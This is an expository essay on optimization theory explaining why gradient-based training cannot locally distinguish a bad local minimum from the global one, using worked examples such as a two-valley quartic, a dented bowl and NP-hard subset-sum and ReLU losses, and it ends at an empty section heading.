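# Why gradient-based training cannot easily tell a deep bad local minimum from the global minimum

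## What training can see from where it stands

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines an input, such as a photograph or the opening of a sentence, with these weights to produce an output. Training is a search for weights that give good outputs, usually judged by a score called the loss, where lower is better. The loss is the distance between the output and the right answer, averaged over all the examples in a data set. If that distance is measured by squared loss, an output of 0.7 where the right answer is 1 has a loss of 0.3² = 0.09.

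For a given network and data set, the loss depends only on the weights, so it can be pictured as a "loss landscape" in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. With two weights, one could draw this landscape as a relief map. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can map more than a tiny part of their landscape. Training therefore relies on local measurements. It computes the loss and the slope at the current weights, moves a little way downhill, and repeats. This procedure can end in a valley whose floor is well above the lowest point in the landscape, and the measurements there may match those at the lowest point in everything except height.

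### How gradient descent moves

The slope reading is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent steps against it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) restates a classical guarantee for this rule. If the gradient never changes by more than ℓ times the distance moved, and η = 1/ℓ, then descent reaches a point where the gradient has length at most ε within ℓ(f(start) − f\*)/ε² steps, where f\* is the lowest loss. This bound does not depend on the number of weights. The guarantee limits the slope at that point but does not establish how close the loss there is to f\*.

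Computing the full gradient requires a pass over every example, so in practice people estimate it from a small random batch. Descent with these estimates is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) writes an SGD step as a full gradient step plus noise, an error that averages to zero and whose variance shrinks as the batch grows.

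The strength of the noise also depends on the step size. In the theory that Zhou, Sun and colleagues present in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), the noise scales with step size divided by batch size. They checked this on small language models. Partway through training, they cut the step size to a sixteenth, made the batch sixteen times larger, or cut the step size to a quarter and made the batch four times larger. These changes all give the same ratio, and the loss curves nearly coincided. Cutting the step size to a quarter without changing the batch gave a visibly different curve.

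### Flat ground

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, which can happen at several kinds of point. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) defines a local minimum as a point with some ball around it, however small, that contains no point with a lower loss. A global minimum is a point where the loss is as low as it gets anywhere. A bad local minimum, also called spurious or suboptimal, is a local minimum whose loss is clearly higher than the global minimum's. Jin and colleagues call every other point with zero gradient a saddle point, including local maxima. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats local maxima as a separate category.

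Curvature helps distinguish the kinds of points where the gradient is zero. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction, positive where the loss bends up and negative where it bends down. A point with zero gradient and positive curvature in every direction is a local minimum. If some direction has negative curvature, the point is a strict saddle, and a small move in that direction lowers the loss. If no direction has negative curvature but some direction has zero curvature, the point may or may not be a local minimum. For example, x³ and x⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, but only x⁴ has a minimum there. A point with zero gradient and no negative curvature is called a second-order stationary point. In practice, algorithms find approximate second-order stationary points, which allow a small tolerance on each condition.

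Sun and colleagues illustrate some of this with a tiny network. It has two weights, v and w, its output is their product, and the target is 1, so the loss is (vw − 1)². At v = w = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is 1, but the curvature along the diagonal v = w is −2, so the point is a strict saddle. Every minimum lies on the curve vw = 1, where the loss is zero, so this landscape has no bad minima.

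For convex functions, local information is always enough to identify a global minimum. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Ye proves that every local minimum of such a function is global. If a lower point existed elsewhere, convexity would keep the loss between the two points at or below the line joining their heights. That line falls from the start, so there would be lower points arbitrarily close to the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction. Ye notes that neural network losses are almost never convex. Without convexity, the absence of lower points nearby does not imply that there are none elsewhere.

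### One weight, two valleys

Take a landscape with a single weight x and the loss

f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.2x.

The squared term alone makes two equal valleys, at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hill between them. The tilt 0.2x raises the right-hand valley and lowers the left-hand one. The loss goes slightly negative, which is harmless because adding 1 everywhere would not change its shape. The slope is 4x³ − 4x + 0.2 and the curvature is 12x² − 4. The slope is zero at three points, and there can be no others because it is a cubic.

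| Point | x | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad local minimum | 0.974 | 0.197 | 0 | 7.38 |
| Top of the barrier | 0.050 | 1.005 | 0 | −3.97 |
| Global minimum | −1.024 | −0.202 | 0 | 8.59 |

Suppose gradient descent starts at x = 1.5 with step size 0.05. The slope there is 7.7, so the first step goes to 1.5 − 0.385 = 1.115. The next two go to 1.051 and 1.019, and the run settles at 0.974. From −1.5 it settles at −1.024, the global minimum. A minimum's basin is the set of starting points from which noiseless descent with small steps ends at that minimum. The hilltop at 0.050 separates the two basins, so a starting point picked at random between −2 and 2 falls in the bad one about 49% of the time. Large steps can overshoot the hilltop. With step size 0.1, a run from x = 2 goes to −0.42 on its first step and finishes at the global minimum.

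The run that settled at 0.974 ended at a point with zero slope and positive curvature, just like the global minimum. The two curvatures differ a little, but the better minimum doesn't necessarily have the larger one.

Let g be a second function that equals f(x) for x ≥ 0 and f(x) + x⁴ for x < 0. The extra term joins smoothly at 0, where g has three continuous derivatives, and it raises the left-hand valley, whose minimum is now at x ≈ −0.731 with a loss of 0.356. The point 0.974, with a loss of 0.197, is therefore a bad minimum of f but the global minimum of g. Because f and g are identical for x ≥ 0, the run from 1.5 would produce the same losses and slopes on both, and all their derivatives agree at 0.974. Curvature doesn't help either, since the global minimum is the more sharply curved of the two in f and the less sharply curved in g.

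Kornowski, Padmanabhan and Shamir (2024) formalize this in *On the Hardness of Meaningful Local Guarantees in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*. They call information local if two functions that coincide on some neighbourhood of a point always give the same answer there. A local algorithm may use every earlier answer to choose its next point, but this doesn't help it tell f from g as long as it stays to the right of zero.

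Because f is a polynomial of degree four, its value and first four derivatives at 0.974 determine it completely, including the better valley. But reconstructing f this way requires knowing beforehand that it is a quartic, which is knowledge about the entire landscape. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large network's loss. Engineers can compute the loss at any weights they choose, but they have no way of knowing which weights to try.

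### What the height is worth

The loss does differ between the two minima of f, but the run at 0.974 measures only the value there, 0.197. That value is 0.400 too high on f and the best possible on g, so it helps only someone who knows what value to expect. Squared loss cannot go below zero, for example, so a run that reaches zero has certainly found a global minimum. A run that stalls at 0.197 may be in a bad local minimum, or the network may be unable to fit the data any better. Knowing the loss floor, the lowest loss the model can reach on the task, would distinguish these two cases.

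Sun and colleagues split the excess loss into the gap between the current loss and the loss the run would reach if it went on forever, and the gap between that limit and the global minimum. After three steps from x = 1.5, the run is at x = 1.019, where the loss on f is 0.205. That is 0.008 above the limit, which is 0.400 above the global minimum. An engineer can tell from the shrinking slope that the 0.008 gap is vanishing, but nothing recorded during the run measures the 0.400 gap.

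### Deep does not mean good

The barrier height of a basin is the smallest rise in loss needed to leave it. Furman and colleagues compute it as the lowest loss on the basin's edge minus the loss at the minimum. For the bad minimum of f this is 1.005 − 0.197 = 0.808, and for the global minimum it is 1.207. With more weights, the lowest point on the edge is typically a saddle point, shaped like a mountain pass. For example, if we add a second weight y and make the loss f(x) + y², the hilltop becomes a saddle point at x = 0.050 and y = 0, because the loss falls away from it along x and rises along y.

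*Landscaper*, a software package for studying loss landscapes (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026), finds barriers in effect by flooding the landscape. As the water rises over f, a pool appears at −1.024 when the level reaches −0.202, a second appears at 0.974 when it reaches 0.197, and the two merge when it reaches 1.005. The second pool's barrier height is 0.808, the amount the water rises between its appearance and the merger. The method needs loss values well away from the minimum, so barrier height, unlike curvature, is not local information. It also takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues typically sample a grid along only two to five directions, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of directions, and there may be an easy path around a barrier that lies outside the sampled slice.

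Here, a minimum is deep when its barrier is high compared with the noise in training. Zhou and colleagues instead use "deeper" for a basin with a lower loss. A minimum can have a high barrier and still have a high loss, just as a crater lake near the top of a volcano can be far deeper than a pond at sea level. When the noise is weak, the minimum at 0.974 is deep despite its poor loss.

### Reaching, leaving, recognising

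A bad minimum does harm only if training ends up in it. In *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?*, Ma (2021) notes that minimising non-convex functions is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method and few expect one. Even so, most researchers believe that practical training gets close to a global minimum. Ma examines the hypothesis that most local minima of the losses people actually use are nearly as good as the global one. Sun and colleagues report that even arbitrarily wide networks can have bad local minima for some data sets, but that training may avoid them.

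Whether training can leave a minimum depends mostly on how high the barrier is relative to the strength of the noise. Noiseless descent with small steps stays at 0.974 forever. SGD can escape, but under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Furman and colleagues estimate that the expected wait is roughly exponential in the ratio of barrier height to noise strength. Barrier height may not be the only thing that confines training. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) examine why training stays in one basin even though low-loss paths often join the basins of large networks. They find that curvature rises along these paths, and that noise then pushes the weights back towards the ends even where the loss is almost flat.

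Recognising a bad minimum is a problem for the people watching the run. In the documentation for the GNU Scientific Library, a standard package of numerical routines, a note called *Caveats* states that there is no way to determine whether a minimum is global. Törn writes in *Global Optimization* that nobody can judge the quality of a solution without additional information or assumptions about the problem. With enough of either, one can sometimes produce a certificate, which is proof that a solution is within a stated distance of the best possible loss. This is easy for f because its formula covers the whole line. The function rises without limit on both sides and has only three flat points, so comparing its heights at those points proves which minimum is global. Nobody can list the flat points of a large network, and theorists often rely on assumptions they cannot check. Zhou and colleagues,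 for instance, analyse late training by assuming that the model is close to some global minimum and approximating the loss around it with a quadratic bowl, although such a bowl would fit a bad minimum just as well.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An engineer who knows that the lowest value of f is −0.202 can immediately recognise the minimum at 0.974 as a bad one, but noiseless descent will still stay there. The run that jumped from 2 to −0.42 escaped the bad minimum, but no local measurement at −1.024 could have shown that it had reached the global minimum.

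## A better basin hidden somewhere in a large space

The run at 0.974 missed a better valley that a few loss measurements to the left of zero would have revealed. Searching the whole line is feasible with one weight, but the number of places where a better basin could be grows exponentially with the number of weights, so a full search is impossible when there are many. A simple proof puts a dent in a smooth loss and counts the places where the dent could be.

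### Where a dent can go

Let the loss have d weights, each between 0 and 1. The possible settings then fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Write m for the centre of the cube and |x − m| for the distance from x to m, and take

f₀(x) = 2|x − m|²/d.

This is a plain bowl, with a loss of 0 at the centre and 1/2 at the corners. Now choose a point c and subtract the bump

b(x) = h(1 − |x − c|²/r²)³ within distance r of c, and 0 elsewhere,

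with r = 1/4 and h = 1. Outside the ball of radius 1/4 around c, the loss is the same as before and never below 0. At c it is one unit lower than before, so at most −1/2. With two or more weights, the centre of the cube lies outside the ball, so it is still a local minimum, but it is now a bad one.

The dent is not especially sharp, which makes it harder to dismiss as a mathematical oddity than a needle-thin one would be. At the edge of the ball, the bump's height, slope and curvature all reach zero, so the pieces join smoothly. The bump's curvature is largest at c, where it has size 6h/r² = 96 in every direction, whatever d is. The bowl adds 4/d, so the total never exceeds 100.

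Cutting every side of the cube in half gives 2^d smaller cubes, each with room for one ball of radius 1/4. The dent therefore has 4 possible places with two weights, 1,024 with ten, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ with a hundred. Every coordinate of each ball's centre is 1/4 or 3/4, so the bowl's height there is 1/8 and the dent lowers it to −7/8. Neighbouring balls touch at a point, but shrinking them slightly separates them. A query, meaning one measurement of the loss and its derivatives at chosen weights, can therefore reveal at most one of the possible dents.

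### Search by fixed rules

A deterministic algorithm always makes the same next query after the same answers. Suppose one runs on the plain bowl and makes at most 2^d − 2 queries. Then at least one ball contains neither a query nor the point the algorithm returns. If we put the dent in that ball and run the algorithm again, its first query gets the same answer as before, so its second query is the same, and so on until it returns the same point. The loss at that point is at least 0, while the lowest loss is at most −7/8.

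With ten weights, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success in 1,022 queries. With a hundred weights, a machine making 10¹⁸ queries per second would need about 40,000 years to check every ball.

Measuring the Hessian and higher derivatives as well doesn't help, because the bowl and the dented bowl are identical around any query outside the ball. Higher derivatives couldn't distinguish the two-valley functions f and g for the same reason. The lower bounds in *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2021) hold even if the oracle, the theorists' name for whatever answers the queries, returns every higher derivative.

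In principle, derivatives at one point can reveal a distant basin if the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series. Those derivatives then determine the whole function, as they do for the quartic f. A network built from smooth functions such as tanh can have an analytic loss. But finding the basin this way generally requires infinitely many derivatives, all measured exactly. For example, a dent shaped like a Gaussian bell curve is analytic, but ten standard deviations from its centre it changes the loss by only about 2 × 10⁻²² of its depth. The relative rounding error of standard 64-bit arithmetic is far larger, at about 10⁻¹⁶.

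If the rest of the loss is flat, even a shallow dent contains the global minimum, and a shallower dent can fit in more places. At the same curvature, a dent of depth 0.01 needs a radius of only 0.025, which leaves 20^d places for it. In general, the number of places for a dent of depth ε grows like (1/ε)^(d/2). This matches a classical bound by Nemirovski and Yudin. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) restates the bound for functions with bounded derivatives up to order p. The worst-case number of queries grows at least like (1/ε)^(d/p), even if each answer includes all derivatives. The dent is the case p = 2, where the curvature is bounded.

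### Search with random choices

That argument requires knowing where the algorithm will look before placing the dent. *The Complexity of Convex Optimization with Mismatched Geometry* (2026) points out that adapting the function to the queries in this way gives no bound for randomised methods. Woodworth and Srebro (2017), in *Lower Bound for Randomized First Order Convex Optimization*, credit Nemirovski and Yudin with treating both deterministic and randomised methods for convex functions, and remark that books and courses rarely cover the randomised case.

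To cover randomised algorithms, we place the dent at random before the search begins. Fixing the algorithm's random seed makes it deterministic. On the plain bowl, its T queries and the point it returns then fall in at most T + 1 balls, so the chance that the dent is in one of them is at most (T + 1)/2^d. This bound holds for every seed, so it also holds on average over seeds. At least one position of the dent must be as hard as the average, so there is a single fixed loss on which the randomised algorithm succeeds with probability at most (T + 1)/2^d. With a hundred weights and 10¹⁸ queries in total, that probability is less than one in a trillion.

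Random search has a small advantage. A deterministic search may have to check nearly every ball, whereas a search in random order finds the dent after checking about half of them on average.

### Flat ground is easy to reach

A small gradient is much easier to find, because the classical bound on the number of steps gradient descent needs doesn't depend on the number of weights. However many weights it has, the dented bowl has a curvature of at most 100 and a starting loss at most 3/2 above its lowest loss. By Carmon and colleagues' version of the bound, three million steps are then enough to bring the gradient down to 0.01.

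With a hundred weights, if a point outside the ball has a gradient this small, it lies within 0.25 of the centre of the visible bowl, where the loss is below 0.0013. Gradient descent can therefore get very close to the bottom of that bowl and still have a loss 7/8 above the global minimum.

Higher derivatives speed up this easier task. For functions whose Hessian doesn't change too fast, a version of Newton's method reaches a gradient of length ε in a number of steps proportional to ε^(−3/2) instead of ε^(−2). Carmon and colleagues prove that both exponents are the best possible for their classes of functions, even for randomised algorithms that measure all derivatives. Derivatives help an algorithm reach a point where the gradient is small, but they carry no information about a dent somewhere else.

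### Many pits of random depth

Kesari and Honorio (2020), in *First Order Methods take Exponential Time to Converge to Global Minimizers*, argue for the same conclusion using many pits instead of one. Their losses have 2^d sites, each with two possible positions for a minimum. The pits are upside-down pyramids with their tops cut off, so the loss has kinks. A hidden sign at each site determines which position is deeper, and a random number adjusts the depth. For each query, a noisy oracle picks ℓ of the 2^d sites at random, flips a biased coin for each, and computes its answer from the results. Kesari and Honorio derive a lower bound of order 2^d/(ℓε²) on the number of queries, where ε is the error.

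They argue that because the depths are random, an algorithm "can never be sure" it has the global minimum until it has identified all the minima. That is true, but an algorithm can find the global minimum without being able to prove it. Suppose there are 2^d pits with independent random depths, and one query measures the depth of one pit exactly. After checking half the pits, an algorithm has an even chance of having found the deepest. To find one of the deepest 1% with 95% probability, it needs to check only 299 pits, however many weights there are. With random depths, a good pit is much easier to find than the single dent in the bowl.

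The theorem is also about the effort of mapping the landscape rather than finding the global minimum. Its error is the total excess loss across a list of supposed minima, so a list containing only the global minimum would have zero error. The proof counts contributions from at least a quarter of the sites.

Part of the exponential number of queries also comes from the noisy oracle, since an answer carries information about the pit at the queried site only if that site is among the ℓ the oracle picked. If ℓ = 2^d, so that every answer covers every site, the bound falls to 1/ε², which doesn't depend on d. The claim in the title is still true, but the dented bowl is a better proof of it, because there the returned point is far above the minimum.

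### The price of a certificate

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) calculates how many function evaluations an algorithm needs to find a near-optimal point and certify its accuracy. The algorithms measure only the function's value and are given an upper bound L on its slope. With each recommended point, they must provide an error certificate that is correct for every function within that slope limit. The paper covers maximisation, but turning the function upside down makes it a minimisation problem.

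The two-valley loss f shows how a slope limit can produce a certificate. Its slope is never steeper than 25 between x = −2 and x = 2. If we divide that stretch into 500 intervals of length 0.008 and measure the loss in the middle of each, no point is more than 0.004 from a measurement. The loss anywhere on the stretch therefore can't be more than 25 × 0.004 = 0.1 below the lowest reading. With d weights, a grid this fine has 500^d points.

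Finding a global minimum and certifying it differ most in difficulty when the loss is constant. The first point evaluated is a global minimum, but if we know only that the slope is at most L, proving that no point is lower by more than ε takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations in d dimensions. With points spaced much more than ε/L apart, a dent deeper than ε could fit between them. Bachoc and colleagues cite a theorem by Nesterov that grid search with about this many evaluations is also optimal for just finding the optimum of the hardest functions with slope limit L.

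Most functions are cheaper to certify than a constant. Suppose that the loss at x is a gap g above the minimum. Because of the slope limit, no point within (g + ε)/L of x can have a loss more than ε below the minimum value, so one measurement clears a ball whose volume is proportional to (g + ε)^d. High ground needs few measurements and ground close to the minimum needs many. Adding up the requirement over the whole region gives the integral

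∫ dx / (f(x) − min f + ε)^d.

Bachoc and colleagues prove that the best possible number of evaluations is nearly proportional to this integral. The constants depend exponentially on d, and the lower bound weakens as the function's true steepest slope approaches L, so the formula is better for comparing losses with the same number of weights than for predicting an exact count. With one weight between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the integral is 100 for a constant loss and only about 4.6 for the loss f(x) = x. A network whose loss was nearly optimal over large regions would be easy to train, but certifying the result would still take a very large number of evaluations.

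### When is it safe to stop?

The arguments so far have assumed a limit on slope or curvature. Without one, a dent can be arbitrarily narrow, and no finite number of measurements can rule it out. Lakshmanan (2024), in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model*, makes this precise for continuous functions on a closed, bounded region. The algorithm is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It can choose any point whose coordinates have finitely many digits, along with any precision, and an oracle returns a rational number within that precision of the function's value there. The algorithm must eventually stop and output a point whose value is within ε of the global minimum, without being given a bound on how fast the function varies.

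Lakshmanan proves that no algorithm can do this for every such function. Suppose every query returns zero and the algorithm stops after n queries. Some other continuous function is also zero at those n points and at the output, but has a deep dip somewhere between them. The algorithm would give the same output for that function, and it would be wrong. Querying gradients and Hessians doesn't help, since they can also be zero at every queried point. Lakshmanan concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given local minimum is global.

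Lakshmanan notes that a simple grid search produces a sequence that converges to the global minimum, even though the minimum is uncomputable in general. It is uncomputable because there is no general way to tell when the grid is fine enough to stop. Knowing a limit on the slope solves this. So does knowing a minimum width for the best basin, because a grid with that spacing is sure to have a point inside the basin, and gradient descent can reach the minimum from there. Weights in a computer also take finitely many values, so a program that tried every setting would eventually stop, but a hundred 32-bit weights have 2³²⁰⁰ possible settings. For real networks the obstacle is the amount of computation a search needs, so the exponential counts are more relevant than the uncomputability theorem.

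### Losses with kinks

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss of such a network can have kinks too, and its gradient may not become small even near a minimum. The function |x|, for instance, has slope 1 or −1 right up to its minimum.

Theorists therefore use a weaker goal called Goldstein stationarity. A point meets this goal if some weighted average of the gradients within a chosen distance δ of it has length at most a chosen tolerance ε. For the function |x| with δ = 0.1, the point 0.05 qualifies because slopes of −1 and 1 both occur within that distance and average to zero. Randomised algorithms can find such points in a number of queries that grows roughly like 1/(δε³) and doesn't depend on the number of weights.

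In September 2026, two papers showed that deterministic algorithms can't do anything similar. Kornowski (2026), in *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proves that they need more than (L/32ε)^(d/2) queries in the worst case, for small enough tolerances. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, independently reached an exponential bound. With a slope limit of 1, a starting loss at most 1 above the lowest, δ = 1/2 and ε = 1/8, Ding and Yuan's lower bound is (7/2)^((d−2)/2), rounded down, or about 4.6 × 10²⁶ queries for a hundred weights. In November, *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (2026) added a lower bound that depends jointly on d, δ and ε.

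Kornowski's oracle answers every query with a loss of 0 and the same gradient. Unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries, some direction w is not nearly parallel to the line between any two queried points. Kornowski then constructs a single loss that matches all the answers and whose gradients near the queried points all have a positive component along w, so no average of them can be zero. Every queried point has a loss of 0, so the algorithm has not reduced the loss at all. Rounding off the kinks over tiny distances doesn't weaken the bound, so the difficulty comes from the lack of a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

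These bounds don't directly apply to neural network training, because it uses random starting weights and random batches. But Kornowski and Shamir show that even a randomised algorithm can need exponentially many queries to achieve the stronger local goal of getting within some fixed distance of a point with a small gradient.

Kornowski and colleagues show that local algorithms can fail even when the loss has no bad minima. For any randomised local algorithm, they construct a loss on which every point with a nearly zero gradient is a global minimum. All T of the algorithm's queries still very probably land at points that are far from locally optimal, meaning that for any distance δ up to 1, some point within δ has a loss lower by more than δ/100. The probability that any query does better is at most 2T·e^(−d/36), where d is the number of weights. With a thousand weights and a million queries,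 that is less than two in a million.

### Real losses are not built to defeat anyone

The proofs choose the loss to suit the algorithm, so they show that every algorithm fails on some loss. They don't show that a single loss defeats every algorithm, since a search that happens to start in the right ball finds the dent immediately. A real network's loss comes from a particular architecture and data set, with no one deliberately hiding dents in it, and it may have nothing like 2^d interchangeable hiding places. The number of hiding places in the proofs therefore can't predict how training will go on any given network.

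The dented bowl is smooth, with bounded values and a curvature of at most 100, so any theorem that guarantees a nearly global minimum in a practical number of queries must make a further assumption that rules it out. Convexity would be enough. So would the special structure of certain problems that Carmon and colleagues list, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, where all second-order stationary points are provably close to global minima. Some network architectures also have helpful structure. Even when the formula for the loss is known, minimising it can be NP-hard.

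The same applies to experiments. Suppose an engineer trains a network from 1,000 random starting points and every run finishes at the same loss. The engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of starting points lead to anything better. This helps in deciding whether to try another thousand, but a better basin could capture a far smaller share than that. On the plain bowl, noiseless descent heads straight for the centre without leaving the smaller cube it started in, so the dent can only capture runs that start in its own small cube. With a hundred weights, that is at most one starting point in 10³⁰, and a thousand runs would almost certainly all finish at the bad minimum. To conclude that no better solution exists, the engineer would need a reason, based on the network itself, to think a good basin could not be that small.

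## A loss that encodes a subset puzzle

The dent in the bowl is hidden only from an algorithm that has to query the loss. Anyone who can read the formula can see the point c in it and go straight there. Other losses are hard to minimise even with the whole formula, because it encodes a puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

### From a puzzle to a loss

The puzzle, subset sum, starts with some positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a target b. Does some subset of the numbers add up to exactly b? To turn this into a loss, give each number a weight xᵢ, which should be 1 if the number is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and take

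L(x) = (Σ aᵢxᵢ − b)² + 10,000 Σ xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)².

The first term is the squared distance from the target. The second is a penalty that is zero only when every weight is 0 or 1. Neither can be negative, so L reaches 0 exactly when some subset adds up to b.

Like the two-valley loss f, L is a polynomial of degree four, so an algorithm given this fact can reconstruct the entire landscape from a single query, and any remaining difficulty is computational.

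### The same miss, opposite verdicts

Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7. Their 16 subsets have 16 different totals: 0, 3, every whole number from 5 to 16, 18 and 21. For the targets 17 and 15, L has one local minimum beside each subset and no others. These minima lie slightly off the exact zeros and ones, because moving the weights a little reduces the miss at a small cost in penalty. If the subset's total is off by r and each weight moves by δᵢ, the loss is approximately

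(r + Σ aᵢδᵢ)² + 10,000 Σ δᵢ².

This is lowest at δᵢ = −r aᵢ/10,119, where 10,119 is 10,000 + 3² + 5² + 6² + 7². The loss there is r² × 10,000/10,119, or about 0.988r².

With b = 17, no subset adds up to b exactly. The subset {5, 6, 7} adds up to 18, and the minimum near it is at about (−0.0003, 0.9995, 0.9994, 0.9993), with a loss of 0.98823. The subset {3, 6, 7} adds up to 16, so it also misses by 1. Its minimum is slightly higher, at 0.98825, once we include the small terms that the approximation leaves out. All the other subsets miss by at least 2, which means a loss of at least 3.9, so the minimum near {5, 6, 7} is global.

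With b = 15, the sum of {3, 6, 7} is 1 too high, just as the sum of {5, 6, 7} was before. But {3, 5, 7} adds up to exactly 15, so the minimum near {3, 6, 7} is a bad one.

| Target | Minimum near | Total | Loss there | Curvature | Lowest loss anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | {5, 6, 7} | 18 | 0.98823 | about 20,000 in every direction | 0.98823 |
| 15 | {3, 6, 7} | 16 | 0.98823 | about 20,000 in every direction | 0 |

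An engineer could work out the four numbers and the target from the derivatives at either point, but would still have to solve the puzzle to know whether 0.98823 is the lowest possible loss.

The bad minimum is also deep unless the noise is very strong. To get from one subset to another, at least one weight must pass through 1/2, where the penalty alone is 10,000/16 = 625, so the barrier height is at least 624. With four numbers, it is easy to see that swapping the 6 for a 5 corrects the total, but in a large puzzle the right subset may share few numbers with one that misses by 1.

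### What NP-hard means

A hundred numbers have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. The best general algorithms for subset sum take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for a hundred. When the numbers are small, a faster method is to go through them one at a time and keep a table of every total reachable so far. This takes about n × b steps, where b is the target sum, so it is impractical if b has a hundred digits.

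An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length in digits. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Subset sum is in NP because the subset is the proof, and a computer can check it by adding up its numbers and comparing the total with the target.

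A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. If it is also in NP, it is NP-complete. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three conditions, such as "p is true" or "q is false", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds.

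To prove that another problem is NP-hard, one translates 3-SAT into it. For subset sum, each variable gets two long numbers, one for "true" and one for "false". Both have a 1 in a digit reserved for that variable, and so does the target, so a correct subset contains exactly one of the two. Each clause also has its own digit, where the target has a 3 and a variable's number has a 1 if its choice satisfies the clause. Two spare numbers per clause, each with a 1 in that digit, can make up the difference as long as at least one choice satisfies the clause. No digit adds up to more than 5, so nothing carries. A fast algorithm for subset sum would therefore solve 3-SAT.

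Writing down L extends the translation by one step, from a subset puzzle to a loss. A polynomial-time method for finding the global minimum of every such loss would therefore solve subset sum in polynomial time and prove that P equals NP. Most theorists expect that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. For puzzles with larger numbers, the factor 10,000 has to grow to keep the lowest loss of an unsolvable puzzle well away from zero.

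It is generally easier to prove that a subset puzzle has a solution than that it has none. For b = 15, the subset {3, 5, 7} proves that the lowest loss is zero. For b = 17, there is also a short proof that no subset works: all four numbers add up to 21, so a subset with total 17 would have to leave out numbers adding up to 4, and none do. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsolvable puzzle. If one existed, every "no" answer to every NP problem would have a short proof, which most theorists doubt. So reaching zero loss is enough to prove that a run has found the global minimum, but if a run stops at a global minimum above zero, such as 0.98823, there may be no short proof that the loss can't go lower.

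### Puzzles inside a single ReLU

Nobody trains a network on L, but we can choose a data set that encodes a puzzle in an ordinary training loss. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, do this with a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. They encode set cover, another NP-complete problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some k sets from a given collection together contain every element.

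The ReLU has one weight w_S for each set S, and two extra weights u and v. The inputs are zeros and ones that select which weights to add up. For a small number ε, the training examples ask for these outputs:

- For each element, u plus the weights of all the sets containing it should give 0.
- For each set S, v + w_S should give ε.
- The weight u alone should give 1.
- The weight v alone should give ε, and this example appears k + 1 times.

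Given a cover, set w_S = −1 for the chosen sets and 0 for the others, with u = 1 and v = ε. Each element is in at least one chosen set, so its total is zero or negative and the output is 0, as required. The only errors come from the chosen sets, where v + w_S = ε − 1 is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 instead of ε. Each chosen set adds ε² to the squared error, so a cover with k sets has a total error of kε². Manurangsi and Reichman prove that, conversely, if any weights achieve an error of kε² or less, the sets with w_S < −v form a cover with at most k sets. An algorithm that could always find the best weights in polynomial time would therefore solve set cover.

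These covers also produce bad local minima. Suppose the elements are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {2, 3}, {1} and {4}. The first two sets form a cover with error 2ε², and the other three form a cover with error 3ε². At either setting, a small change in the weights leaves the output for each chosen set at 0, so that set still adds ε² to the error, and no other example can add a negative amount. Both are therefore local minima with zero gradient. To know that 3ε² is not the best possible error, one has to know that a smaller cover exists. The gap of ε² is tiny, but scaling up the data can make it arbitrarily large.

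If zero error is possible, a single ReLU is easy to train. Each positive label then fixes the weighted total exactly, and each zero label requires the total to be at most zero. A computer can solve these linear constraints in polynomial time. Manurangsi and Reichman show that with two ReLUs, even deciding whether zero error is possible is NP-hard. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) extends this to any fixed number of ReLUs above one.

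### Few inputs, exact weights

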